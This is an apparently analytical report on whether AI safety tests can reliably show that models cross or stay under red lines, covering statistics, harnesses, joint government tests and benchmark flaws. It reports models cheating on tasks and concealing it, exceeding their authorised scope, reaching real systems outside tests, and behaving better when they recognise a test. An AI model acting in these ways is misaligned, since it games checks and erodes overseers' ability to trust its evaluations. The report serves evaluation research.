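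Newer tests are designed to more closely resemble real laboratory work. OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science* introduces 100 tasks based on raw experimental data, because charts and images chosen for scientific papers may hide the ambiguity of ordinary results. Such a test should predict laboratory success better than a quiz does, but someone has to check. METR proposes running laboratory trials about twice a year to calibrate the quick tests that companies use for each release. This would work only if a company can still tighten a model's safeguards after release, which it can't do once it has published the model's files.

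### Rare harms and clean results

Even a valid test has trouble with rare failures. Suppose a tester makes *n* independent attempts to get forbidden help and the model refuses every time. If its true failure rate is *p*, the chance of a clean run is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on *p* is the highest rate at which a clean run would still happen 5% of the time:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is very close to −*p*, so:

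*p* ≈ 3 / *n*

Under the rule of three, if a model completes *n* trials without a failure, the 95% upper bound on its failure rate is about 3/*n*. After 300 clean trials the failure rate could still be 1%, and after 3,000 it could be 0.1%. To show that a model stays below one failure in a million, a tester needs about three million clean trials. A single failure raises the bound to about 4.7/*n*, so the tester then needs about 4.7 million trials.

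A computer can easily send three million prompts, but they are unlikely to be independent. Test designers tend to write a few templates and vary the wording, and a model that refuses one version will probably refuse the others. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) applies a standard correction for this. If prompts come in families of 25 and the correlation within each family is only 0.1, a set of prompts carries about 29% as much information as the same number of independent prompts. A test that required three million independent prompts would then need more than ten million.

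Nuclear engineers have a way to avoid such numbers. Jackson and colleagues describe the American Reactor Safety Study of 1975, which broke a reactor accident down into smaller failures, estimated the probability of each and combined them. An AI developer could try the same with layers of safeguards. If refusal training, an input filter and an output filter each miss one dangerous request in 100, and they fail independently, one dangerous request in a million gets through. By the rule of three, each layer would need only about 300 trials without a miss to support the one-in-100 estimate.

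The weak point is again the assumption that the layers fail independently. An unusual phrasing or a rare language might get past all three. If that happened once in 10,000 requests, the real failure rate would be at least 100 times the limit, and 300 trials would miss the problem 97% of the time. Jackson and colleagues also point out that classical risk assessment assumes engineers can list most of the ways a system can fail, which is a poor assumption for language models.

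### How far a benchmark should change a belief

The rule of three gives a bound on the failure rate. Kaur, of APIsec Research Labs, asks how far a clean result should shift someone's belief that a model is dangerous. She compares the probability of a clean run if the model fails at some unacceptable rate with the probability if it fails at half that rate. A clean run is more likely at the lower rate, and the ratio of the two probabilities shows how strongly the result favours that rate.

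Take AdvBench, a well-known set of 520 harmful requests, and someone who starts out 50% sure that the model is unacceptable. If the unacceptable rate is one failure in 100, a clean run should bring that person down to about 7%. If it is one in 1,000, a clean run should bring them down only to about 44%. For a rate of one in a million, even 100,000 clean prompts would get them only to 49%. Kaur calculates how many prompts a tester needs at different rates:

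| Unacceptable failure rate | Chance that a model failing at this rate passes 520 prompts cleanly | Clean prompts needed to keep that chance below 5% | Clean prompts needed to cut the odds of danger 100-fold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 0.5% | 299 | 915 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 59.4% | 2,995 | 9,204 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 94.9% | 29,956 | 92,097 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 99.5% | 299,572 | 921,028 |

She assumes that testers can run at most 100,000 independent trials. At that limit, if the unacceptable rate is below about one in 72,000, a clean result can't even halve the odds that the model is dangerous. In that case, she recommends that testers stop asking for bigger benchmarks and rely on other kinds of evidence.

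Kaur also compared eight existing benchmarks with these requirements. At a rate of one in 100, seven of the eight are large enough to meet the 5% standard. At one in 1,000, none is, because the largest has 2,100 items. She compared the benchmarks only by size, so the results can't show which of them have good questions. Two of the eight don't measure harmful answers. XSTest checks whether a model refuses harmless requests, and SafetyBench is a multiple-choice quiz. Kaur justifies grouping all eight by saying that people cite them to support the same kind of claim.

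The mathematics is simple and, as she says, dates from 1983. The numbers depend more on her assumptions. She assumed the failure rates because few companies publish real ones. A tester who could find ten million independent prompts would move the boundary a hundredfold. Her comparison with half the unacceptable rate is also demanding. If the alternative were a model that almost never fails, the tester would need about half as many prompts to shift belief by the same amount. None of these changes would let existing benchmarks test a one-in-a-million limit.

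A better search for failures is more promising. Kaur gives an invented example in which a skilled team gets a dangerous answer from 90% of unsafe models but only 10% of acceptable ones. If that team fails once, the odds of danger fall ninefold, about as much as they would after 4,400 clean prompts at a rate of one in 1,000. If the team also succeeded against 85% of acceptable models, a single failure would mean very little. Attackers' success rate is therefore uninformative until someone has tried the same methods on a model known to be dangerous and on one known to be acceptable. Kaur notes that laboratories often have a suitable dangerous model but almost never report how often their methods work on it. The comparison would mislead if the model under test recognised the test and the reference model didn't.

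This calculation counts an entire campaign as one trial. If an expert sends 100 prompts, each adapted to the previous reply, a laboratory that reported them as 100 trials would greatly exaggerate its evidence.

### Ruling a danger in and ruling it out

For some red lines, one success in a test is almost enough to show that a model is over the line. If a line forbids models that can copy themselves to a rented server, a tester who sees a model do this, and can repeat the result, has shown that the model is over the line. Even a hundred failures wouldn't show that the model is unable to do it.

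For a line on uplift, however, a tester has to compare success rates with and without AI, because people sometimes succeed without it. Five novices in the laboratory trial completed the core tasks with only the internet, so one success with a model's help doesn't show that the model provided uplift. Even the comparison may well not settle whether the line has been crossed.

Companies have used precautionary ratings to deal with this uncertainty. Hindustan Times reports that in 2025 OpenAI, Anthropic and Google strengthened their safety measures because they could no longer rule out that their models would help people with little scientific background develop biological weapons. OpenAI's "High" rating for biology is one of these precautionary ratings.

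The evidence behind these decisions was suggestive at best. Results on the Virology Capabilities Test influenced them, according to Hindustan Times. In Anthropic's own trials, novices with a model did notably better at planning how to acquire a biological weapon, and Zhang and colleagues report that this contributed to the stricter safeguards for Claude Opus 4. But they also note that some earlier uplift studies involved only eight to ten people. The evidence was reasonable support for saying that the danger couldn't be ruled out, but very weak support for saying that the model would get a novice to a weapon.

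Cyber evaluations can supply stronger evidence, because a tester can let a model attack a copy of a real network and see whether it gets in. Breaking into that copy is much closer to the feared harm than answering a virology question correctly is to causing an outbreak. OpenAI gave GPT-6 Astra its "Critical" cyber rating in September 2026, a month after saying that it could not rule that level out. A company can say that it can't rule out a capability when its tests are merely inconclusive, but it needs a demonstration to conclude that the model has the capability. If a rating system uses the same word in both cases, governments can't tell which one they are responding to.

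Anthropic concluded, also in September 2026, that Claude Opus 5.5 had reached the company's CB-1 level for chemical and biological weapons but not CB-2, the level for novel weapons. To classify a model below CB-2, Anthropic has to argue that the model lacks an ability. The laboratory trial provides little evidence for this because it tested novices on established methods. METR expects trials of expert teams working on novel designs to be substantially harder, because experts are hard to recruit and success at new research is hard to define.

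### When companies place the burden of proof differently

The 13% chance from the laboratory trial could lead two companies with different standards of proof to opposite conclusions about identical models. Company A treats a model as over the twofold line unless the company is 95% sure that the model is under, and Company B treats a model as under unless the company is 95% sure that the model is over. The trial's data meet neither standard, so A would announce that its model had crossed the line and B would announce that its model hadn't.

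The two rules also give companies different incentives to do research. Company A can escape its rating only with better evidence, so it has a reason to pay for a large trial. If its model gave no help, the company would need about 360 novices in each group for an 80% chance of ruling out a doubling. Company B benefits from testing less, because a small, noisy trial will almost never prove that its model is over the line. If a shared red line let each company decide where the burden of proof falls, it would favor the company that tested least.

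Kaur sets the standard of proof by comparing how bad each of the two possible mistakes would be. If releasing a dangerous model would be 100 times as bad as needlessly delaying a safe one, a company should release only when the chance of danger is below about 1%. At a 13% chance, it should release only if releasing a dangerous model would be less than about seven times as bad as delaying a safe one. Under this rule, people would argue about a number instead of who has to prove what, and regulators could publish that number and apply it to every company.

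How much worse a missed danger is than a false alarm depends on what happens when a model crosses the line. If the consequence is a filter that sometimes refuses a biologist's legitimate question, missing a real danger could easily be 1,000 times worse than a false alarm, and a 13% chance is ample reason to switch the filter on. METR adds that companies can wrongly refuse fewer questions by building and testing such filters before they urgently need them. If the consequence is an order to stop developing new models for several years, a false alarm does far more harm, and two governments could reasonably make opposite decisions based on the same 13% chance.

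## Do results agree between testers, and between the test and real use?

Two governments can also reach opposite verdicts because their testers got different scores from the same model, even when neither tester made a mistake.

### Harness and budget

In September 2026 ARC Prize, an organisation that runs reasoning benchmarks, reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on ARC-AGI-3 with one harness and 99.9% with another (*OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*). The test is a set of unfamiliar turn-based games without instructions, so a model has to work out the rules and the goal by playing. The two scores show how much a harness can affect a result, although skill at these games isn't dangerous.

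In the Standard harness, the model carries forward only the notes it chooses to write. The Provider Adapter harness uses features that OpenAI designed for its own models. It preserves the model's hidden reasoning from one request to the next and condenses long conversations so that earlier work stays available. ARC Prize ran both harnesses at six levels of reasoning effort, a setting for how much reasoning the model does before it answers:

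| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

If a red line were set at 90%, Astra would cross it in every run with the adapter and in none with the Standard harness. More reasoning doesn't close the gap, since the adapter's lowest score is 34 points above the Standard harness's highest.

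According to ARC Prize, the Standard harness shows how models from different companies compare under the same minimal conditions, while the adapter shows what a model can do with the features its developer built for it. The adapter results are the relevant ones for a red line on capability, because someone misusing a model would pick whatever harness works best. But if regulators test every model in its developer's own harness, they can't easily tell whether a difference in scores comes from the models or the software around them.

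Readers also confuse scores from the two setups. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* describes a widely repeated comparison between Astra's 99.9% and its predecessor GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%. Astra's score came from the adapter and Sol's from the Standard harness. Two months earlier, OpenAI had complained in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) that the official harness understated Sol's performance.

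The computing budget poses the same problem. On its shorter hacking tasks, the UK's AI Security Institute limits each attempt to 2.5 million tokens, the fragments of text that a model reads and writes. The institute's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* explains that the limit makes results comparable over time but understates what frontier models can do. Without the limit, the latest models succeed so often that the institute can't calculate a time horizon. In its larger attack simulations, it allows up to 100 million tokens and expects that an even bigger budget would raise scores further. A tester therefore has to choose between a score that can be compared with last year's and one that is close to the model's limit, and the second matters more for a capability line.

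### Scoring a model that cheats

When METR tried to measure GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon in June 2026, it got three very different answers from one set of runs. The model often cheated, which means that it exploited faults in the test or used strategies that the task ruled out. METR (2026) detected this more often than in any other public model it had tested with the same kind of harness. The time horizon depended on how METR scored those attempts:

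| Treatment of cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as a failure (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard the attempt | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as a success | Over 270 hours | Beyond the range METR considers reliable |

Each rule has a drawback. Counting cheating as failure treats the model as unable to do a task it might have managed honestly. Counting it as success credits the model with work it didn't do. Discarding the attempts left METR with no data on several of the long tasks that would have been most informative. The best rule may depend on the red line, because a model that finds a hole in the test software has shown some skill at hacking but hasn't shown that it can do research.

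The essay that criticised OpenAI's self-improvement threshold proposed stopping development at a time horizon of two months, or roughly 350 working hours. Sol is well below that limit under METR's usual rule. If METR discards the runs in which Sol cheated, the estimate is still below the limit, but its interval extends far above it. If METR counts cheating as success, Sol could be on either side of the limit.

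METR considers none of the three figures robust. It relied instead on other benchmark scores, which OpenAI supplied, and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities. From these it concluded that Sol didn't meet OpenAI's "Critical" threshold for self-improvement. That seems a sensible judgement, but a second laboratory couldn't reproduce it by rerunning the tasks. METR believes the prompts and the exact wording of the instructions affect how often a model cheats, so the second laboratory might not see the same amount of cheating.

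OpenAI's communications and legal teams also had to approve METR's post. METR says the review didn't change its conclusions but warns the public not to rely on the evaluation as formal oversight.

### Three runs in ten or six

Results also differ by chance, especially when a test is expensive to repeat. The British institute runs a 32-step simulated attack on a corporate network that would take human experts about 20 hours. The Decoder reports that an earlier version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview completed the attack in 3 of 10 attempts and a newer version in 6 of 10. With so few attempts, chance could account for some of the apparent doubling.

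Fisher's exact test measures how easily chance could produce such a difference. Nine of the 20 runs succeeded. If the two versions were equally capable, those nine successes would split five and four about 63% of the time, and six and three or more unevenly the other 37%. So *p* is about 0.37, far above the usual 0.05 threshold.

The two versions may still differ in capability. The 95% confidence intervals for their success rates are about 7% to 65% for the older version and 26% to 88% for the newer one. Even if the true rates were 30% and 60%, ten runs of each version would show a significant difference only about one time in eight. For an 80% chance of finding it, the institute would need between 40 and 50 runs of each. The newer version also completed a second simulation that no model had solved before, in 3 of 10 attempts, which is further evidence that it is stronger.

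The reported result for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 on the same 32-step attack also changed. Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026) reported that the model succeeded in 2 of 10 runs, but UK AISI later reported 3 of 10. A difference of one run in ten could easily be due to chance.

The wording of a red line can affect how much this noise matters. If the line is "completes the attack in more than half of attempts", the older version of Mythos falls below it and the newer one above it, although neither result is strong enough to support that verdict. Both versions cross the line if it is "can complete the attack at least once in ten attempts". A model with a 30% success rate has a 97% chance of at least one success in ten. The second wording also reflects the danger better if an attacker can fail several times without alerting anyone.

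A regulator might try to settle disagreements about capability by taking the highest score that any tester obtains. With small samples, this rule would produce false alarms. If five laboratories each run a model ten times and its true success rate is 30%, there is about a 21% chance that at least one sees six or more successes. The regulator could avoid most of these errors by repeating the highest-scoring set-up with new runs before accepting its score.

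### Joint tests by governments

Members of a network of government testing institutes have run three joint exercises to find out why their results differ. The network was founded in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes and is now called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (NAAIMES). Its ten members include the United States, the United Kingdom, the European Union, Japan and Kenya.

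In the first, the American, British and Singaporean institutes tested Llama 3.1 405B, a downloadable model from Meta. Their scores on school maths problems differed by more than five percentage points, although all three gave the model eight worked examples and prompted it to reason step by step. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving International Testing of Foundation Models* traces the gap to differences in how the teams' software extracted the final answer from the model's text and in how much the teams let the model write. After the teams shared their code and logs, Singapore's score rose from 89.9% to 96.2%, close to the American 96.4% and the British 94.8%.

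On a reading-comprehension test, the teams deliberately wrote different prompts. The British team gave basic instructions and got a score of 73.3. The Singaporean team added four examples to its basic instructions and got 77.5. The American team had the model reason step by step, spent more time improving its prompt, and got 82.7. If a red line had been set at 80, the same model would have crossed it only in the American team's test.

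The second exercise examined how well models follow safety rules in different languages (Australian Department of Industry, *Improving international testing of foundation AI models*, 2025). The third tested agents, which are models that use tools to carry out tasks over many steps (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, *International Joint Testing Exercise*, 2026).

In the hacking part of that exercise, the British, Australian and EU teams tested two open models on two sets of security puzzles. They started from a shared baseline of ten attempts per puzzle, a 2.5-million-token limit and the same tools. Then they changed one setting at a time, such as the prompt, the tools, the token limit or the temperature, which controls how random a model's output is.

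Most of these changes made little difference to the overall results. Doubling the token limit produced almost no extra successes, quite unlike the British institute's experience with newer models, so a budget that is generous for one model may be too small for the next. Higher temperature hurt one model's performance and barely affected the other's. (The report's analysis and its recommendations disagree about which model was which.)

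The choice of capture-the-flag puzzles affected scores far more than any setting did. With the baseline prompt, one model solved about 68% of one set and about 11% of the other, though both are supposed to measure hacking ability. A treaty that set a threshold for "success on capture-the-flag tasks" would therefore leave open which puzzles to use, the choice that affects the result most.

Faults in the test environment also affected the results. The researchers found signs of faults, such as missing files or failed connections, in 13% of one model's failed runs and 40% of the other's. One puzzle's instructions misnamed a file, which caused four failures in ten attempts. The affected puzzles were still solvable, but the scores may understate what the models could do.

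The other part of the exercise covered fraud and leaks of sensitive information, with 156 tasks in each of nine languages. Singapore ran the main tests for everyone, so this part shows more about differences between graders than between laboratories. In 15% to 41% of cases, depending on the judge and the language, human graders and the two AI models that served as judges disagreed on whether an agent had behaved safely. The AI judges were usually more lenient. For example, some passed an agent that had begun a harmful task and then paused to ask a question, while people failed it because it had already done part of the harm. Human graders also sometimes disagreed with one another, for instance about whether an agent may send a patient's data to a doctor without removing the patient's name.

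Seah and colleagues recommend that testers first try several settings on a few tasks, choose the best settings for each model, and set the token limit above the point where more tokens stop helping. They also recommend checking that every task can be solved and agreeing in advance on what counts as a pass in ambiguous cases.

The network's first guidance, NAAIMES's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), recommends that testers always score outputs in the same way but allows them to vary prompts and settings. A prompt poorly suited to a model reveals little about what that model can do. To keep this variation from inflating scores, testers should tune their prompts on one set of questions and report results on another. They should also record the model version, the provider, all settings and every change they tried.

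The guidance answers the disagreements in the first exercise well, but it covers only tests that software can grade automatically. It excludes uplift studies, propensity tests, attempts to get round safeguards, and expert assessments of a model's skill, which are the tests that most red lines need. It also leaves most of the special problems of testing agents to other documents. According to UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), the network will pay particular attention to agents in its next guidance.

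### The model and the product

Testers may also disagree because they tested different systems under the same name. The product that a customer uses has safeguards, and it may also add search, tools and a memory of earlier conversations to the model. For its evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol, METR received both the final version and one that OpenAI called "railfree". If a red line forbids AI systems that give effective help with a weapon, one tester could find that the unprotected model gives such help and another that the product refuses. Both would be right, so whoever writes the red line would have to specify which result counts.

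A model's name isn't specific enough either. The two versions of Mythos Preview in the British test shared a name, and UK AISI notes that later versions of the same model can change the institute's estimates of what frontier models can do. NAAIMES adds that hosting companies may serve the same model with materially different capabilities, for example because some compress it to save computing power or accept shorter inputs.

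Products are much harder to compare than models. Singapore AISI's *How should evaluators test AI systems (as opposed to models)?* (2026) explains that product test results are difficult to compare because each product's risks depend on its purpose, users and safeguards. The institute knows of no universal pass mark. It suggests that testers instead identify failures that are unacceptable however well the product does overall, and retest after each fix until those failures stop. These failures resemble red lines, but testers define them separately for each product. UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* reports that the network's members agree that testers should evaluate whole systems but haven't settled on how.

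The two kinds of red line that testers can check need different set-ups:

| | Line on capability | Line on behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| What to test | The model with safeguards off | Each product as its users get it |
| Harness and budget | The best that testers can find | The same as in ordinary use |
| Why a low score may mislead | Testers may have missed a better method | The model may have recognised the test |
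| When to test again | After a new version or a better harness | Also after any change to filters, tools or instructions |

The capability test matters more for a downloadable model, because users can remove the safeguards or build their own product without them. The product test may matter more for a model available only through its developer, but the developer would have to repeat it for every product, including versions with weaker filters for selected customers.

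### Recognising a test

The main threat to tests of behaviour is evaluation awareness, which is a model's recognition that it is being tested. Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception, and OpenAI studied this in *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*, published in September 2025. They trained OpenAI's o3 model to avoid covert actions, such as deliberately withholding information relevant to a task. Across 26 evaluations, the rate of covert actions fell from 13% to 0.4%. But the model often wrote in its reasoning that it might be in a test. The researchers found causal evidence that this awareness reduced covert actions and that unawareness increased them, so they couldn't rule out that some of the improvement came from the model recognising tests.

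Suppose a model takes a forbidden action in 10% of cases when it doesn't recognise a test, and never when it does. If it recognises four out of five tests, testers will measure a rate of 2%. If further training makes it recognise 49 out of 50 tests, the measured rate will fall to 0.2%, even though the model's behaviour in ordinary use hasn't changed.

Testers can look in a model's written reasoning for signs that it is aware of being tested, but this gives only a minimum count. In the third joint exercise, graders noticed at least two cases for one model and five for the other among the 156 English tasks. NAAIMES warns that a model may be aware of a test without mentioning it, and that measuring such awareness is an open research problem. It advises testers to report any awareness they see alongside the score.

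Awareness of being tested doesn't always make a model look safer. In one of the joint exercise's fraud tasks, an agent generated a false identity for an official application, described its actions as a simulation, and advised using such simulations responsibly. It might have refused if it had thought the task was real. Some of this awareness came from unconvincing imitation tools, so Seah and colleagues recommend more realistic ones. These would help with clumsy tests, but a more capable model may also notice subtler signs.

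A low rate of misconduct in a test can mean that the model behaves well or that it hides its misconduct well. METR observed GPT-5.6 Sol cheating and concealing misbehaviour fairly openly, and took some comfort from this because it suggests that OpenAI's monitoring would also catch worse tendencies. If a future model misbehaved much less, METR could become more worried, since the model might have learned to avoid detection. METR doesn't think a traditional test before release can determine which explanation is right, because that requires deep access to the developer's internal systems. Both kinds of model would pass a red line that sets a maximum rate of misconduct.

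### From conduct in tests to conduct in use

Even if no model recognised a test, a model's propensity would still depend heavily on the situation. After an incident in which its agents went beyond a test, OpenAI built an evaluation that gives a model a difficult or impossible task and checks whether it exceeds its authorised scope. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.6 Sol, without the safeguards used in production, did so 48% of the time and GPT-6 Astra never did.

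A British government test ranked the same two models in the opposite order. *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (The Next Web, September 2026) describes a simulation in which models could attack targets outside their assignment. An early version of Astra, with OpenAI's cyber filters off, completed such an attack in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for Sol.

The results don't contradict each other, because the tests presented different situations and may have used different versions of Astra. OpenAI may also have trained Astra to avoid the kind of behaviour its own test measures, which would be good practice but would make the test a poorer guide to other situations. The British figures count completed attacks, so Sol may have attempted just as many but completed fewer because it was less skilled. Under a red line that banned models from exceeding their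 authorised scope in more than 10% of runs, Sol would fail on the first test and Astra on the second.

Lack of skill can look like good behaviour in simpler tests too. In the third joint exercise, one model seemed safer in Farsi than in English on tasks about sensitive information. The Canadian team that graded the Farsi results concluded that the model was worse in Farsi at using the tools it needed to carry out harmful instructions. The team expects models to become less safe in Farsi as their command of the language improves. Testers can partly correct for lack of skill by recording attempts as well as completed actions.

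In July 2026 the British institute recorded 19 unsanctioned actions in 122 runs. If each action came from a different run, about 16% of runs included one, with a 95% confidence interval from 10% to 23%. The interval accounts only for chance, so the rate in ordinary use could fall well outside it if the tasks, instructions or permissions were different.

Capability results don't transfer directly to real use either. The simulated networks that Mythos attacked were small and undefended, and the model started with access to them. A real company may have staff and software that detect an intruder, so success in the simulation probably overstates the chance of success against a well-defended target. The limited token budgets have the opposite effect. UK AISI plans to add active defences, which would reduce the overstatement.

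In 2026, agents under test also reached real systems outside their test environments. These incidents prove that such actions are possible outside a simulation, which is enough to show a breach if a red line forbids them outright. They are weaker evidence of how agents behave in ordinary use, because an agent might have mistaken the outside system for part of its test. To calculate an incident rate that a red line could use, developers would have to report how many comparable runs had no incident, and count incidents in the same way.

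## Does an indicator keep its meaning as models and tests change?

Comparing results over several years is harder still, because the tests change along with the models. A model can end up on the other side of a red line whose wording nobody has touched, and any of four changes could be responsible:

| What changes | Example | What a new verdict means |
|---|---|---|
| The model | A developer trains a more capable successor | The danger may have grown |
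| The elicitation | Someone builds a better harness for a model already in use | The ability may have been there all along |
| The test | Testers replace tasks or correct their statistics | Possibly nothing about the model |
| The threshold | A company redefines the line, or what it will do when a model crosses it | The rule is different, whatever the model can do |

Several of these changes usually happen together. According to *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR picks a harness for each new model and adjusts it on a small set of practice tasks. Part of the difference between two models' scores may therefore come from the harness.

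### One model on both sides of a five-hour line

Suppose a treaty forbids models with a 50% time horizon of more than five hours. In December 2025 METR announced an estimate of 4 hours 49 minutes for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, so the treaty would have allowed it. In January 2026 METR revised its tasks and raised its estimate for the same model to 5 hours 20 minutes, which would have put it over the limit.

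To estimate a time horizon, METR has a model attempt each task several times and fits a curve to the results:

*chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^β)*

Here *t* is the time a skilled person needs for the task, *β* is how steeply the chance of success falls as tasks get longer, and *h* is the time horizon, the task length at which that chance is one half. METR fits *h* to all the tasks at once, so a different set of tasks can change *h* even if the model stays the same.

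METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) describes the revision. METR added 73 tasks, removed 15 and altered 53, which took the suite from 170 tasks to 228. It also switched its evaluation software from Vivaria, which it had built itself, to the UK AI Security Institute's Inspect. METR ran Opus 4.5 on the old tasks with both programs, which makes it possible to separate the two changes:

| Tasks | Software | 50% time horizon | Over five hours? |
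|---|---|---|---|
| Old | Vivaria | 289 minutes | No |
| Old | Inspect | 270 minutes | No |
| New | Inspect | 320 minutes | Yes |
| New, if a later correction took off 20% | Inspect | 256 minutes | No |

The new software lowered the estimate by 19 minutes and the new tasks raised it by 50, though chance contributed to both differences.

The last row is hypothetical. In March 2026 METR fixed a statistical mistake that had made its fitted curves slightly too shallow, which exaggerated the horizons of the strongest models. According to METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026), the fix cut recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20%. A cut of a little over 6% would make Opus 4.5 legal again. It could have gone from legal to banned and back within about three months without anyone changing the model or the treaty.

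None of these verdicts was secure. The confidence interval for Opus 4.5 ran from 1 hour 50 minutes to 21 hours on the old suite and from 2 hours 50 minutes to 12 hours on the new one. A regulator that needed 95% confidence before banning the model could not have justified a ban on either suite. In METR's *Time horizon limitations* (2026), one of the method's main authors writes that many people overstate its precision. The critique *You're gonna need a bigger boat benchmark METR* points out that the intervals for GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet overlap substantially, although the models came out 15 months apart and the later one was obviously better.

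The revision also affected models unevenly, so no single factor converts old horizons into new ones. GPT-5's estimate rose by 55%, from 138 minutes to 214, while those for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%. METR thinks the new tasks probably come from a slightly different distribution of difficulty, but considers the new suite an improvement overall.

### Saturation

A test is saturated when models do so well on it that it can no longer distinguish between them or rule anything out. Most of the biology benchmarks on which models now beat experts are saturated, so their scores no longer help rule out the danger, but they don't prove it either.

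In February 2026, Anthropic wrote in the system card for Claude Opus 4.6 that the model had saturated most of the company's automated tests of AI research, which "no longer provide useful evidence" for ruling out the next level of autonomy. The company relied mainly on the staff survey described earlier, so the opinions of 16 employees replaced scores that outsiders could have tried to reproduce. Under time pressure, it had also used Opus 4.6 extensively to debug its evaluation software and analyse results, so an error by the model could have affected its own evaluation.

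The system card describes the company's hacking tests as saturated too. Opus 4.6 solved nearly all the puzzles in Cybench when it had 30 attempts at each, but only 66% of those in CyberGym with one attempt. A score of 66% leaves plenty of room to tell models apart, so CyberGym can be saturated only in the sense that it no longer rules out the dangerous ability.

METR's new suite also neared its limit quickly. METR had increased the number of tasks that take people eight hours or longer from 14 to 31. A month later, METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) called the suite "now nearly saturated". In May, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its chart, along with a notice that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable. No task in the suite takes longer than 30 hours, and METR has measured human times for only five of the 31 long tasks and estimated the rest.

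A line at five hours is now too low to separate frontier models, and the suite can't reliably test a line at 24 hours. A critic of OpenAI proposed a line at two months, or about 350 working hours, which is more than 20 times the suite's limit. Building longer tasks may only help temporarily. A METR staff member writes in *I underestimated AI capabilities again* that the evaluation team might struggle to create comparable software tasks hard enough to measure AI agents through the end of 2026.

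Close to the top of a test, the result also depends more on how analysts process the data. METR tried several reasonable alternatives on Opus 4.6, then its top-scoring model:

| Analysis of Claude Opus 4.6 | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|
| Standard method, after the March correction | 11 hours 59 minutes |
| Treat every attempt at a task under 15 minutes as a success | About 9 hours |
| Adjust for errors in the task lengths | 7 hours 38 minutes |
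| Leave out tasks that are public | 7 hours 11 minutes |
| Leave out public tasks and adjust for errors | 5 hours 20 minutes |

In the second row, the model's time horizon falls even though the model is given credit for tasks it failed. The formula assumes that a strong model will succeed almost every time on very short tasks. A few failures on those tasks make the best-fitting curve shallower, so it drops to 50% at a longer task length. Counting them as successes makes the curve steeper, which lowers the time horizon. A developer could therefore bring a model back under a ten-hour line by making it more reliable at trivial tasks.

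The adjustment for task lengths is very uncertain. METR estimates that 80% of individual human times are within a factor of about three of a task's true length. The lengths of the longest tasks in a noisy list are probably overestimated, which would inflate the horizons of the best models, but METR can't say by how much. It also says that most reasonable choices keep the result inside the existing confidence interval, and that the choice of tasks matters more than the choice of method. This is reassuring for anyone following a trend over several years, but it doesn't help a regulator who has to decide whether one model is above ten hours.

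Saturated tests are still useful. If a small or specialised model fails the easy tasks, its developer can rule out the danger with little effort. The tests can also serve as yellow lines, where a pass means the developer should run a harder test.

### Leaked and faulty questions

A score can also lose its meaning because the benchmark itself is flawed. In SWE-bench Verified, for years a standard test of programming, models try to fix real bugs, and test programs check each fix. In February 2026 OpenAI announced that the benchmark was no longer a useful measure of coding ability. It had found that frontier models had seen some of the problems in training. It had also audited 138 problems that models often failed to solve, 27.6% of the set, and found that at least 59.4% of those had faulty tests that reject correct solutions.

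That is about 82 problems, or 16% of the whole benchmark. If those tests rejected every correct solution, a perfect programmer would score about 84%. A red line at 90% would then never catch a model on skill alone. Only a model that had learned the particular answers the faulty tests accept could cross it. (OpenAI chose problems that models tended to fail, so the share of faulty ones in the rest of the set is probably lower.)

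Leaks usually raise scores, and faults of this kind lower them. These effects can partly cancel out, so a plausible score is not evidence that the questions are sound.

Careful testers also find flaws in their tests. METR removed or redefined 55 of its original 170 tasks, generally because the instructions were confusing, a model could easily cheat, or the scoring contained errors. Leaks are harder to establish. *How to game the METR plot* points out that only 14 of METR's tasks were one to four hours long, the range that mattered in 2025, and that their topics were public. A developer could raise its model's time horizon by training on those topics, perhaps unintentionally.

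Leaving out the public tasks cut METR's time-horizon estimate for Opus 4.6 by 40%, while most models' estimates changed by 5% to 10%. Nearly all of the difference came from five public tasks on AI research, including one on which Opus 4.5 had never succeeded and Opus 4.6 always did. Anthropic told METR that it hadn't trained on any of the public tasks, and METR's simple checks found no sign that the model had memorised them. The model also did well on similar optimisation problems elsewhere. METR suspects that the gap mostly reflects how strongly a few tasks can affect the estimate, which seems right on this evidence. Still, Opus 4.6 would have crossed a ten-hour threshold only if the public tasks were counted.

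### When a company changes the line

All twelve company policies that METR compared in December 2025 allow for revisions. A company can revise the threshold, changing which models exceed it, or revise what it has promised to do about those models.

In February 2026, Anthropic changed the consequence of crossing its lines by dropping its commitment to pause. It also moved the lines. The 2025 policy that METR quotes set its highest weapons level at substantial help to "moderately resourced state programs", whether through new designs or by speeding up existing processes. The current higher level, CB-2, concerns novel chemical and biological weapons. A model that helped a state produce a known agent much faster might therefore cross the old line but not the new one.

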